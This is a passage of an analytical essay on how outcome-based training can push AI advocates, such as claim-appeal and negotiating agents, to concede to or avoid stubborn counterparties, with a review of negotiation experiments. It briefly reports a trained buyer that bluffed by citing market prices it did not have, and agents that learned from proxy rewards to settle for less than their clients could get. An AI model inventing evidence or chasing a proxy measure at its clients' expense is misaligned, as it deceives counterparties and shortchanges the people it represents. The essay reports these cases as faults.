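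Russo proves that the relative gain from one round of imitation depends on how much success rates vary between actions. In his example, an agent chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. So imitation preserves old habits. It does not by itself teach an advocate to give in to an opponent that never changes its position, but an advocate that already gives up after one letter will continue to do so.

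Training on past results can teach an advocate to give in when a long fight would have worked but hardly anyone tried it. Suppose that people appealed 10 of B's 1,000 denials through every stage and won 5. They sent a single letter about each of the other 990 and won 99. Long fights succeeded five times as often, but they supply only 5 of the 104 winning examples. After one round of imitating those examples, the advocate fights to the end in just under 5% of cases against B. Each round multiplies the odds of a long fight by five, so after three rounds the advocate would fight to the end in more than half of cases. But each round needs fresh results, which could take months to arrive. If nobody in the original data fought B to the end, more rounds won't help, because the method never forces the advocate to try something new.

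Imitation leads to avoidance more quickly if the advocate also chooses which cases to bring. Half the recorded appeals were against B, but only a seventh of the successful ones were. An advocate that copies the successful choices will bring a seventh of its cases against B. If its developer repeats the process, the odds of choosing A over B multiply by six each time, and after three rounds B's share falls below half a percent.

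An advocate can also learn to give in because of how its developer defines a win. Suppose an advocate facing B can hold out for the full 500 dollars, which works 10% of the time, or offer to settle for 100, which B accepts 40% of the time. Holding out earns 50 dollars on average, and settling earns 40. If past advocates did each equally often and the developer counts any payment as a win, four fifths of the winning examples are settlements. The advocate learns to settle, although this earns its clients less.

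Russo would call "any payment" a proxy reward, a measure of success that differs from the real goal. The developer could measure success more faithfully by counting each case as a win with a probability proportional to the amount recovered. In this example, the advocate would then learn to hold out five times in nine. The developer could also count only payments above 100 dollars, which would teach the advocate always to hold out. In a simulation, Russo finds that raising the threshold helps up to a point, after which it favours gambles with poor average results.

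Imitation can therefore make an advocate tougher or softer. In an experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, the imitation stage made most of their models choosier about deals.

### Predicting success

A success predictor leads more directly to avoidance because the counterparty's identity is often one of its inputs. The model that Campos and colleagues built to predict claim denials takes as an input the insurer's name, which is one of eleven fictional names. In *Overcoming Denied Claims* (2024), Aspirion, a company that recovers denied claims for hospitals, lists payer information among the inputs for predicting whether an appeal will succeed, and says that an accurate model needs roughly 10,000 past examples. In *Deep Claim* (2020), Kim, Sridharan and colleagues used 2.9 million claims from two American health systems to predict how multiple insurers would respond to new claims. With that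 much data, a model could learn each insurer's habits in some detail.

Removing the insurer's name might not prevent this. The model by Campos and colleagues also uses the insurer's average claim amount, which could identify the insurer.

The order in which the agent pursues claims also depends on how it uses the prediction. Aspirion describes simpler systems that rank claims by the probability of winning, and more advanced ones that multiply that probability by the claim's value. The simpler method ranks a $5,000 claim against B below a $100 claim against A. The more advanced method ranks it above a $500 claim against A, because its expected value is $500 and the other claim's is $300. But the more advanced method still ranks a $500 claim against B below a $100 claim against A, and the agent may never get to the claim against B if it or its human colleagues have limited time.

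In a pilot with some of its clients, Aspirion's first scoring model raised success rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. Staff may have reached good cases sooner, or they may have spent less time on insurers that resist, and the overall success rate doesn't show which.

Even an accurate prediction can be too coarse. Suppose 200 of B's 1,000 denials are of strong claims, and B reverses 30% of these on appeal. The other 800 are of weak claims, and B reverses 5% of those. The average is still 10%. Appealing a strong claim nets 90 dollars on average, while appealing a weak one loses 35. An agent that relies on B's average will drop all 1,000 claims, but one that can recognise strong claims will appeal 200 and net 18,000 dollars for its clients. Under the first agent, a client with a strong claim would lose out just because B is the insurer.

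### Rewarding one case at a time

Reinforcement learning can teach an advocate to concede if any acceptable deal scores better than deadlock. In the sale of the machine, paying the 95 that the seller asks gives the buyer a reward of 0.125, while walking away gives zero. Suppose some sellers would come down to 80 if the buyer held out, for a reward of 0.5, and the rest would never move. Holding out then earns a higher average reward only if more than 25% of sellers would come down. If the developer also deducts 0.3 for a deadlock, as Tabacof and Joglekar do, that threshold rises to about 53%.

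A buyer's advocate that cannot tell the sellers apart has to treat them all alike. If more than three quarters of them never lower their price, training with the zero reward favours paying everyone 95, including those who were bluffing. With the penalty, that threshold falls to just under half.

The training algorithm can amplify this incentive. Bergemann and colleagues use group relative policy optimization, in which a model attempts the same negotiation eight times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. It then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average.

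Suppose the seller never moves, and in eight attempts the buyer holds out seven times and gives in once. The seven deadlocks score zero and the deal scores x, if we ignore the parts of the reward for well-formed messages and consistent offers. After the adjustment, the deal scores about 2.6 whatever x is, so a deal that gives the buyer 1% of the surplus gets almost the same encouragement as one that gives it 50%. A better deal would outscore a worse one if both appeared in the same group, but this seller never offers a better one. If the buyer holds out all eight times, every attempt gets the same reward, so the algorithm does not encourage holding out.

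Bergemann and colleagues point to a related flaw in their reward. The outcome score is zero both when the model sensibly walks away and when it accepts a deal at a loss, so the model can gain only by closing a deal. Their models did become more willing to close at this stage.

Scoring cases separately also leaves out deterrence. Suppose the agent fights 1,000 of B's denials and loses 10,000 dollars for its clients. If B responds by paying 20 claims of 500 dollars each that would otherwise have gone unpaid, the clients as a group recover the loss, and any further such payments give them a net gain. B might not respond, since that depends on its own costs.

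Case-by-case rewards leave out this gain because a claim that B pays at the outset never becomes an appeal, so it does not appear in the agent's results. The rewards from all 1,000 appeals would still add up to a loss of 10,000 dollars.

### The cases that nobody brings

Once the agent drops B, it gets no more results from B, so its estimate stays at 10% even if B comes under new management and starts reversing 40% of denials. This is the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

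D'Amour ran into the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company found out whether applicants would repay only if its loan officers approved them. It could therefore easily test an AI system that was stricter than the officers, by checking whether the borrowers the system would have refused had defaulted. Testing a more generous system was much harder, because the additional borrowers had never received a loan.

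Records of appeals have the same asymmetry. If people used to appeal every denial, a developer can use the old records to confirm that dropping appeals to B saves money. After a few years without those appeals, the new records won't show whether resuming them would make money. Each missing appeal could have produced anything from a loss of 60 dollars to a gain of 440. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that learning about a group of cases that is never selected typically requires strong assumptions. Assuming that B treats appeals about a certain drug as other insurers do would be unwise, because B is known for being unusually stubborn.

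The agent might also stop appealing an insurer's denials because of bad luck. Suppose a new insurer, C, reverses 20% of denials, so that an appeal nets 40 dollars on average. The agent tries ten appeals and stops if it wins fewer than two. This will happen about 38% of the time, and the agent will then forgo an average of 40 dollars on every later claim without discovering its mistake. If C reversed only 5%, the agent would wrongly continue about 9% of the time, but further losses would soon reveal the mistake.

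Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it persists even if a learner only cuts back on a disappointing option instead of abandoning it. In one example, the true average payoff is zero, and the learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. It underestimates the option about 59% of the time. The bias disappears as results accumulate, so an advocate that keeps bringing thousands of appeals against every insurer should have little of it. But if the advocate stops appealing against an insurer completely, the error can last. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), a paper on software that improves its own system for understanding videos, proves a similar result for automated searches. If a search rejects an option early and never retries it, its estimate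 of that option remains biased downwards.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The agent may also change how B behaves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. Similarly, if an agent predicts that appeals against B will fail and stops bringing them, B has less reason to review its denials carefully, and the next appeal may be even less likely to succeed.

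Developers normally choose a model's parameters, θ, to minimise its average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model and write it as D(θ). The performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

which is the average loss ℓ on the data Z that arise once the model is in use. A performatively optimal model has the lowest such risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. The two can differ.

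Suppose that B would pay 50 of the 1,000 claims at the outset if the agent always appealed. The agent's clients would gain 25,000 dollars from those payments and lose 9,500 on the other 950 appeals, a net gain of 15,500 a year. They gain nothing if the agent stops appealing B's denials, yet only that policy is stable under retraining. Once the agent has stopped, retraining won't make it resume, because the last known reversal rate still implies a loss of 10 dollars per appeal. If the agent always appeals, retraining will make it stop, because the data would show 950 appeals that lost 10 dollars each but not that those appeals were the reason B paid the other 50 claims.

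*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that stable models can perform very badly, and that a learner has to anticipate its own effects instead of just retraining. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data. That condition may fail when a small change in an estimate makes the agent stop appealing an insurer's decisions. Their framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but an insurer might take years to notice that an agent had stopped appealing.

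Checking the predictor's accuracy may not reveal the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer but now gives it only to those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although they respond to it best. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model looks at least as accurate as before.

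The same thing happens if the agent goes from appealing all 2,000 denials to appealing only A's. At first, a predictor that knows only the insurer has a 77% chance of ranking a randomly chosen paid client above a randomly chosen unpaid one, with ties counting as half. After the change, this rises to 86%, because none of B's customers get paid. The predictor looks better even though 100 people go without money they would have won. At $60 an appeal, B's customers as a group still save more than they lose, but they wouldn't if appeals were much cheaper.

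However, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in accuracy can accompany a benefit if nobody received the treatment before. Few customers appeal today, so an agent that appealed only against A would help A's customers and leave most of B's roughly where they are now.

### What would keep the agent fighting

If an appeal cost 5 dollars instead of 60, fighting B would net 45 dollars per claim, and the break-even reversal rate would fall from 12% to 1%. The agent would then fight B even without counting any deterrent effect. AI can make appeals cheaper to write, but patients may still have to find their medical records and ask a doctor for a letter, so the full cost could be well above 5 dollars. Cheap appeals also would not prevent the agent from conceding. If B offered 50 dollars to close each 500-dollar claim, accepting would beat an appeal worth 45 dollars when each case is judged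 separately.

The agent would need to be trained on money recovered, net of costs, not on its success rate. It wins 35% of its appeals when it appeals against both insurers and 60% when it appeals only against A. An agent rewarded for its success rate would therefore stop appealing against B even at 5 dollars an appeal, which would cost B's 1,000 customers 45,000 dollars in total.

An advocate rewarded for surplus may also concede or avoid counterparties only temporarily. Partway through training, the seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* approached fewer buyers and sold at close to cost, but it later approached more of them and got better prices. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues softened its opening offers after a period of deadlock, then toughened them again. In both cases better deals were available, but an immovable opponent would not have offered them.

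Exploration would address the missing data. If the agent appealed a random 50 of B's 1,000 denials at the original cost, it would win 5 appeals and lose 500 dollars on average. If B's reversal rate rose to 30%, the agent would win 15 on average, enough to notice the change. But 50 appeals would probably be too few to make B change its policy, so the agent would not learn from them what fighting every denial could achieve.

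To learn that, the agent would need a reward that covered many cases over a long period and included claims that B paid at the outset. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares two ways of training an agent that makes simulated approval decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out how each decision affects the population's later behavior, while the alternative includes this effect by calculating how the population responds to the agent's policy. A developer of appeal agents would need a realistic simulation of how insurers respond, which is harder to obtain than a file of past results.

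Even with a suitable reward, the effect might be hard to detect. Suppose the agent's clients send B 5,000 claims a year and B denies a fifth of them. If the claims are independent, the yearly number of denials would vary by chance alone with a standard deviation of about 28. The 20 extra payments needed to cover the cost of fighting B would be hard to distinguish from luck in a single year.

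## What do experiments with trained negotiating agents show?

Several research groups have trained language models on the results of negotiations and compared them with the same models before training. Most of the trained agents bargain harder than the originals, which is evidence against the worry that outcome training makes an advocate give in too easily. But nearly all of the opponents in these experiments were willing to make concessions. In the one experiment with a seller that made almost none, the seller earned more from the trained buyer by being stubborn than by bargaining normally. Against untrained buyers, the same stubbornness lost the seller almost all of its earnings.

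### A tournament between five models

Bergemann and colleagues built a simulated market in which two models haggle over an item from Craigslist or Amazon. The seller posts a price, the buyer responds, and they take turns for up to ten rounds. On its turn, a model can look up past prices, send a message, make an offer, respond to one, or quit. Models make binding offers separately from the chat, so the software can track exactly what each side offered and when. The instructions advise all models, including the untrained ones, on negotiating tactics such as opening aggressively and making smaller concessions over time.

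The researchers first ran a tournament that involved no training. Five general-purpose models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings but not in the other 200.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly, giving up 55% of its remaining room in each round. It closed 96% of the possible deals and kept 77% of the surplus on the deals it closed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded most slowly as a seller, giving up 43% of its remaining room per round. It kept 73% of the surplus but had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 92%. A seller's earnings per possible deal, calculated as its deal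 rate multiplied by its share of the surplus, were 74% of the surplus for o3, 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 46% and 55% for the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have lost a few sales by conceding slowly, but it still earned more than every seller except o3.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the softest buyer, giving up 67% of its remaining room per round and keeping only 24% of the surplus. It also had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, at 86%. The five models differ in too many ways to show that softness caused this, but the result fits poorly with the idea that an advocate that concedes quickly will at least close deals reliably.

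Hard bargaining also pushed some sellers into deals they should have refused. When no profitable deal existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost 11.5% of the time. Its average across all five buyers was 2.3%, so essentially all of these losing sales were to o3, which conceded more slowly than any other buyer. A tough counterparty can therefore profit from a model not trained to negotiate.

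### Imitation made the models choosier, and reinforcement learning undid it

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had played against itself, and then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. In a total of 19,200 negotiations, the researchers tested each version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

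| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller's deal rate, against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate, against o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus, against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus, against o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |

The deal rates cover only negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides, and the shares cover only completed deals. After imitation, the 14B seller missed more than half of the sales it could have made. The 8B buyer kept nearly twice as much of the surplus as before against GPT-4.1, and more than three times as much against o3-mini. Reinforcement learning then returned both models' results to roughly their original levels.

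Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which favoured closing a deal and did not penalise losses. The 8B seller's mistakes fit this explanation. When no profitable deal existed, it sold below cost to GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation, and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%, worse than before any training. The 14B seller hardly ever sold below cost at any stage.

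The explanation works better for the 14B seller than for the 8B buyer. After imitation, the seller closed 49.3% of possible deals and kept at most about 68% of the surplus on them, an average of at most about 0.34 per possible deal. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99.0% and kept 40.2%, an average of 0.40, so closing more sales at worse prices was an improvement by the standard of the reward. The buyer closed 69.8% of possible deals after imitation and kept 40.8% of the surplus on them, an average of 0.28. After reinforcement learning, it could not have averaged more than 0.20 even if it had closed every deal, so reinforcement learning lowered the quantity that the outcome part of the reward was supposed to raise.

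Something else must have contributed to the buyer's decline. The scoring may have contributed, since well-formed messages and consistent offers accounted for up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points available in each negotiation. Comparing attempts only within small groups may also have encouraged poor deals. The training, which Bergemann and colleagues call a pilot study, does not separate these possible causes.

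Of the two test opponents, o3-mini bargained harder than GPT-4.1, though neither was stubborn. The difference in the buyer's results against them roughly measures how much a seller gains by being tougher. Before training, the 8B buyer kept 11 percentage points less of the surplus against o3-mini than against GPT-4.1. The gap was 5 points after imitation and 9 after reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore reduced the advantage of being the tougher seller, and reinforcement learning reversed most of that reduction.

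### A buyer that learned to haggle

Liu and colleagues got a very different result without any imitation stage. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of the same model. Their reward for a deal is

R = (B − P)/|B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price. When the budget exceeds the cost, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. When it does not, any deal gives a negative reward, because the software never lets the seller go below its cost. A deadlock scores zero and a bid above the budget −1.

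The buyer went through four phases in 60 rounds of training. It usually opened close to its budget at first, but learned to open much lower in the first dozen rounds. Between rounds 12 and 20 it opened so low that sellers often walked away, and its deal rate fell to its lowest point. From round 20 to 30 it raised its opening bids slightly, and the deal rate recovered. It then lowered its bids again, but the deal rate held at about 90%. Liu and colleagues credit persuasion for the difference, since the negotiations also grew longer, with the buyer talking the seller down over several turns.

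In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer bid $50, heard that the seller wanted $60, and offered its entire budget. The trained buyer bid $10, then $25, then $30, which it called its best offer, and the seller accepted. That gave the buyer 79% of the surplus instead of none.

On 128 products it had not seen before, the trained buyer closed 92% of deals and kept 84% of the surplus on them. Before training, it closed 73% and kept 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with high reasoning, closed as many deals as the trained buyer but kept only 44% of the surplus. Training an agent with zero reward for deadlock therefore does not necessarily make it concede too easily.

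The buyer also learned to walk away from negotiations. When no deal could benefit both sides, its average reward rose from −0.44 towards zero, the score for walking away. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of deals, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer, but the trained buyer's average reward was more than twice as high.

### The unyielding seller

Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer, without retraining it, against sellers with different personalities. They instructed one seller to be overly stubborn, to refuse almost every offer, and not to give in until it got the maximum for itself. The underlying model, products, costs and budgets stayed the same. This is close to the ideal comparison, in which counterparties differ only in how stubborn they are.

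GPT-5.4 closed 6.6% of deals with this seller, down from 91.8% with the ordinary one. The trained buyer closed 40%.

The paper reports the buyers' earnings, but whether stubbornness benefits the seller depends on the seller's earnings, which can be roughly estimated from the deal rates and the buyers' shares. GPT-5.4 reached a deal with the ordinary seller in 91.8% of negotiations and kept 0.438 of the surplus on each deal. Counting failed negotiations as zero, that seller therefore earned 0.918 × (1 − 0.438) ≈ 0.52 of the surplus per negotiation. The table repeats the calculation for other buyers.

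| Buyer | Deal rate, ordinary seller | Ordinary seller's earnings | Deal rate, unyielding seller | Unyielding seller's earnings | Buyer's reward, unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.8% | 0.52 | 6.6% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91.2% | 0.57 | 8.0% | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3 30B before training | 73.4% | 0.56 | 0.8% | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3 30B after training | 92.0% | 0.15 | 40.0% | 0.27 | 0.12 |

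The seller loses most of its income by being stubborn with the three buyers that have no negotiation training, but being stubborn with the trained buyer raises its income from about 0.15 of the surplus to 0.27.

The estimate of the unyielding seller's earnings depends on how the buyer's share of the surplus was averaged. Liu and colleagues define this share, which they call the bargained ratio, as an average over completed deals, and report 0.133 for the trained buyer. But keeping 0.133 of the surplus in the 40% of negotiations that ended in a deal would give an average reward of only 0.05, and they report 0.117. The ratio in the tests with different personalities therefore seems to be an average over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero. The seller's earnings are then 0.400 − 0.133 ≈ 0.27. Under the stated definition they would be 0.400 × (1 − 0.133) ≈ 0.35, and the seller would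 gain even more from being stubborn.

The bargained ratio for GPT-5.4 also differs within the paper. It is 0.016 in the main text and 0.034 in the appendix, which is the only place with deal rates for this test. Read the same way, either figure means the seller gets 0.05 or less.

In the sale of the machine, where 40 is at stake, the stubborn seller's average profit would rise from about 6 to 11 with the trained buyer but fall from about 21 to 1 with GPT-5.4. The trained buyer's average share falls by about 0.64, of which the seller gains only 0.12. The rest is lost when negotiations fail.

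The trained buyer accepted worse terms from a stubborn seller than from a similar seller that was willing to bargain. On the deals it closed, it kept about a third of the surplus (0.133/0.400) with the stubborn seller and 84% with the ordinary one. But stubbornness helps sellers against this buyer partly because those who bargain with it earn so little. A stubborn seller facing the trained buyer still earns only about half of what an ordinary seller earns from GPT-5.4.

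The trained buyer did comparatively well for its client. Its average reward of 0.117 was the highest of any buyer in the test, and refusing every deal with this seller would have earned zero. Any harm would come later, when sellers respond. Suppose a seller cannot tell its buyers apart, and some resemble the trained buyer while the rest resemble GPT-5.4. Stubbornness would benefit the seller only if at least four in five buyers resembled the trained one. With fewer, the lost sales to buyers like GPT-5.4 would outweigh the gain.

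The comparison with the same model before training has a flaw, although it looks like the cleanest evidence that training changed the seller's incentive. The untrained buyer bid over its budget in 37% of negotiations with the unyielding seller, and the software ended each of those negotiations with no sale, whereas a real seller would have taken the money. If all of those bids had become sales at exactly the budget, the unyielding seller would have earned about 0.37 from the untrained buyer instead of 0.01. That is still less than the 0.56 it could earn by bargaining normally.

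The experiment has other limitations as evidence about advocates trained on stubborn opponents. The buyer never met such a seller in training, so its concessions show how habits from ordinary haggling carry over, but not what it would have learned from repeated refusals. It also had only six turns, which gave it little time to outlast the seller. And the seller was not completely immovable, since the buyer kept a third of the surplus when they agreed. A seller that never left its opening price might have made fewer sales at better prices, and it is unclear whether it would have earned more.

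Results with the insulting and begging sellers suggest that the trained buyer responds to resistance more generally. On the same reading of the figures, a seller instructed to insult and threaten the buyer earned about 0.23, more than the ordinary seller. One that begged for a better price earned about 0.07.

### Agents that learned to hold out

Work from Microsoft Research also provides evidence that outcome training can make an agent firmer. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including haggling over prices, dividing supplies between campers, negotiating a job offer and scheduling meetings. The reward depended only on the final result and was zero for most negotiations that ended without agreement.

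In the Craigslist task, the untrained buyer usually opened at its own target price and then moved quickly towards the seller's. With a listing at $275 and a target of $209, it opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer bid $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and settled at $190. It used firm language, such as "final offer", in 23% of its messages, up from 3% before training. In a second buying task, the untrained model opened at 96% of the most it was willing to pay and often revealed that limit in its first message. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed the limit.

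The scheduling task shows most clearly that scoring no deal as zero need not push an agent towards agreement. In this task, the other party asks for a meeting at a time that suits the agent's client badly, although better times exist. A version of the model without training on this task scheduled a meeting in 92% of cases, and 63% of all cases scored zero for the client. After training, the model scheduled a meeting in 74% of cases, but the share that scored zero fell to 35%, and the share that got the client's favourite time rose from 16% to 38%. The worst time scored zero, the same as no meeting, so the agent lost nothing by refusing it and sometimes got a better one.

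In the Craigslist task, Hua and colleagues trained a buyer by imitation and then reinforcement learning, as Bergemann and colleagues did, but got the opposite result. Reinforcement learning made their buyer open lower and concede more slowly than after imitation alone. Their reward depended only on the outcome, and their algorithm and model were also different, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. But both studies gave a reward of zero for deadlock, so that cannot by itself explain why Bergemann and colleagues' buyer became softer.

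The imitation stage was essential in that task because reinforcement learning alone failed to improve the buyer. The untrained model rarely made a low opening offer, so it had no good results to learn from. An advocate that never holds out against stubborn opponents could struggle to learn to do so for the same reason.

Some of the new firmness came from bluffing. The Craigslist buyer learned to cite market prices for comparable items, although it had no information about them. Hua and colleagues count this as a limitation. Inventing evidence would be a serious fault in an advocate making a legal or medical case.

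Tabacof and Joglekar offer a harder test of the incentive to close, because their reward penalises deadlock. The sellers still became more demanding. Before training, they rarely named terms in their first message. After training at the higher of two main learning rates, one of the two largest sellers almost always did and the other usually did, and their opening proposals covered about 70% of the contract. These proposals would have scored about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, and the final deals scored about 0.13 less. The 12-billion-parameter seller's average score rose from 0.525 to 0.601.

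However, these sellers had cooperative opponents. Each side was told that any deal better than its reservation price was preferable to no deal, so a buyer who held out for much more would have violated its instructions.

When trained at a very high learning rate, one small seller in the same study improved mainly against the test buyer from the same model family as its training buyers. Its average score was therefore a misleading guide to how well it would do against a different kind of counterparty.

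In an older example, from 2022, Green and Plunkett trained neural networks on records of real negotiations in eBay's Best Offer system, which makes their agents closer to an advocate trained on past cases. According to Bergemann and colleagues, these agents outperformed human buyers by making more aggressive opening offers and bargaining for longer. Training on past results can evidently produce firm bargaining when the records include enough sellers who lower their prices for a buyer who waits.

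### Opening offers and leverage

Low opening bids may work so well because language models rely heavily on the first number proposed. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models without negotiation training bargain over a car purchase with ten terms to settle. They varied the weight each side gave to price relative to the other terms. That weight was only weakly related to the final price, while the first price that either side proposed strongly predicted it.

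The models had problems beyond misunderstanding each other. When the researchers told the seller what the buyer cared about, the seller usually identified those priorities correctly in its reasoning, but then used the information to accommodate the buyer. The buyer's average score rose by 0.069, and the seller's fell by 0.044. Requiring both sides to plan an explicit trade before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient, and it led to more deadlocks when both sides had been told each other's priorities.

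A counterparty could exploit this by naming an extreme price first, without being stubborn. Stubbornness would give it a further advantage only if the model failed to close the remaining gap. The trained agents' results are also harder to interpret, because a buyer that learns to open at $10 may be exploiting a weakness in language-model sellers. It might do less well against an insurer whose staff follow a written policy.

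Untrained models also make poor use of a strong position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied the sale of a house that the buyer valued at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. Human negotiators typically settled at the midpoint of $230,000. The researchers gave four small OpenAI models stronger or weaker alternatives to a deal and varied the time pressure. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios when it had background information about the house. Several models made larger concessions when they had the advantage.

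A good outside option cannot protect a client from a stubborn opponent if the advocate ignores that option. These models are small and old by current standards, and each negotiated only with itself, so newer models may do better. But the result is a reason to check whether an advocate's behaviour changes when its client has an outside option.

### Sellers that choose their buyers

Almost all of this evidence is about concession. Most of the experiments assign the agent a counterparty, so the agent can end a negotiation but cannot choose whom to approach.

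In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a seller with one item chooses which buyers to pursue. The buyers have private budgets and all make opening offers, but the seller cannot send enough messages to bargain fully with each of them. Untrained models tended to focus on the highest early bid, which is a form of avoidance because a rich buyer who opens low gets little attention. Outcome training reduced this avoidance in this market. The trained seller probed more buyers and closed more deals with those who had high budgets. It also did well against negotiation styles that were not in its training.

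The result may not carry over to insurance appeals. This seller earns more money when it discovers that a buyer making a low offer is rich, so the reward encourages it to check. An appeals agent that checks whether an insurer with a record of refusals will pay may only get more refusals. The seller also loses nothing by ignoring the other buyers once it has made a good sale, whereas a client whose insurer refuses to pay usually cannot take the same claim to another insurer.

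Competition can also change what an agent needs to learn. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (November 2026) compared nine types of negotiating software in a tournament. An agent trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer matches once rivals were competing for the same scarce customers. The same type of agent avoided this collapse when it trained against rivals, but it then failed because the data it received in use didn't match the data it received in training.

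None of these studies compared an agent trained against counterparties that refuse to move with the same agent trained against flexible ones. Such an experiment could keep the buyer, products and reward fixed and vary only the proportion of immovable sellers in training. If the worry about outcome training is right, buyers trained with more immovable sellers should accept worse terms from bluffing sellers in later tests. But they might instead learn to recognise a hopeless negotiation and walk away, as the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues did when no profitable deal existed.

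## What can a counterparty gain by knowing that it faces a learner?

The trained buyers in these experiments had stopped learning by the time they met a stubborn seller. Many advocates will keep learning from their results, and a counterparty that knows this can refuse a deal now to change what the advocate asks for later. The counterparty doesn't need to convince the advocate that it is a commitment type, because a simple learner reacts only to the refusals.

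Suppose an advocate and a counterparty repeatedly divide 100 between them. In each round, both name a demand. If the demands total 100 or less, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. The advocate considers only two demands, 50 and 40, which it initially values at 50 and 40. It makes whichever demand it currently values more, then moves that demand's value a tenth of the way towards what it received.

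If the counterparty always demands 60, the advocate's demand for 50 keeps failing, and the value the advocate assigns to that demand falls from 50 to 45, then 40.5, then 36.45. After three failed rounds the advocate switches to demanding 40, gets it, and never goes back. The counterparty could have had 50 a round by demanding 50, so it loses 150 over the three failed rounds. After that it gets 10 more a round than it would have by demanding 50, so it breaks even after 18 rounds in all and is ahead from then on.

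An advocate that learns faster is cheaper to exploit.

| Size of the advocate's step towards each result | Failed rounds before it switches | Cost to the counterparty | Rounds until the counterparty breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1 | 50 | 6 |
| A tenth | 3 | 150 | 18 |
| A hundredth | 23 | 1,150 | 138 |

How much the counterparty loses by holding out also depends on the default outcome. If it kept 30 whenever the two sides failed to agree, it would lose only 60 over three failures and would break even after nine rounds. An insurer that keeps the money after a denial may lose even less.

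The counterparty's gain also depends on the advocate never trying 50 again. If the advocate went back to 50 in one round out of ten, the counterparty would average 54 a round instead of 60. If the advocate did so in more than one round out of six, the counterparty would average less than the 50 it would get from an even split.

### Bullying a learning algorithm

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call this kind of strategy Bully. Bully works out a learner's best response to each action that Bully could repeat forever. It then picks the action that earns it the most given that response and plays that action in every round, whatever happens.

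Littman and Stone tested Bully against Q-learning. Much like the advocate above, this algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, but it sometimes acts at random. In one game, chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. If neither swerves, each gets 1. Bully never swerves. After 25,000 rounds, Bully was averaging about 3.4 a round, while learners playing each other averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. The payoffs imply that a learner facing Bully earned about 1.5. Littman and Stone conclude that chicken gives players "an incentive to act stupid". But two Bullies would crash every time and get 1 each.

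Bully gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A learner facing constant defection learns to defect too, and Bully averaged only 1.2, while mutual cooperation would have given each player 3. Stubbornness helps only if giving way is the learner's best response. In a third game, where both players wanted to match each other's choice, Bully even helped the learner. Pairs of learners often got stuck on the worse of two matching choices, but Bully's persistence led the learner facing it to the better one.

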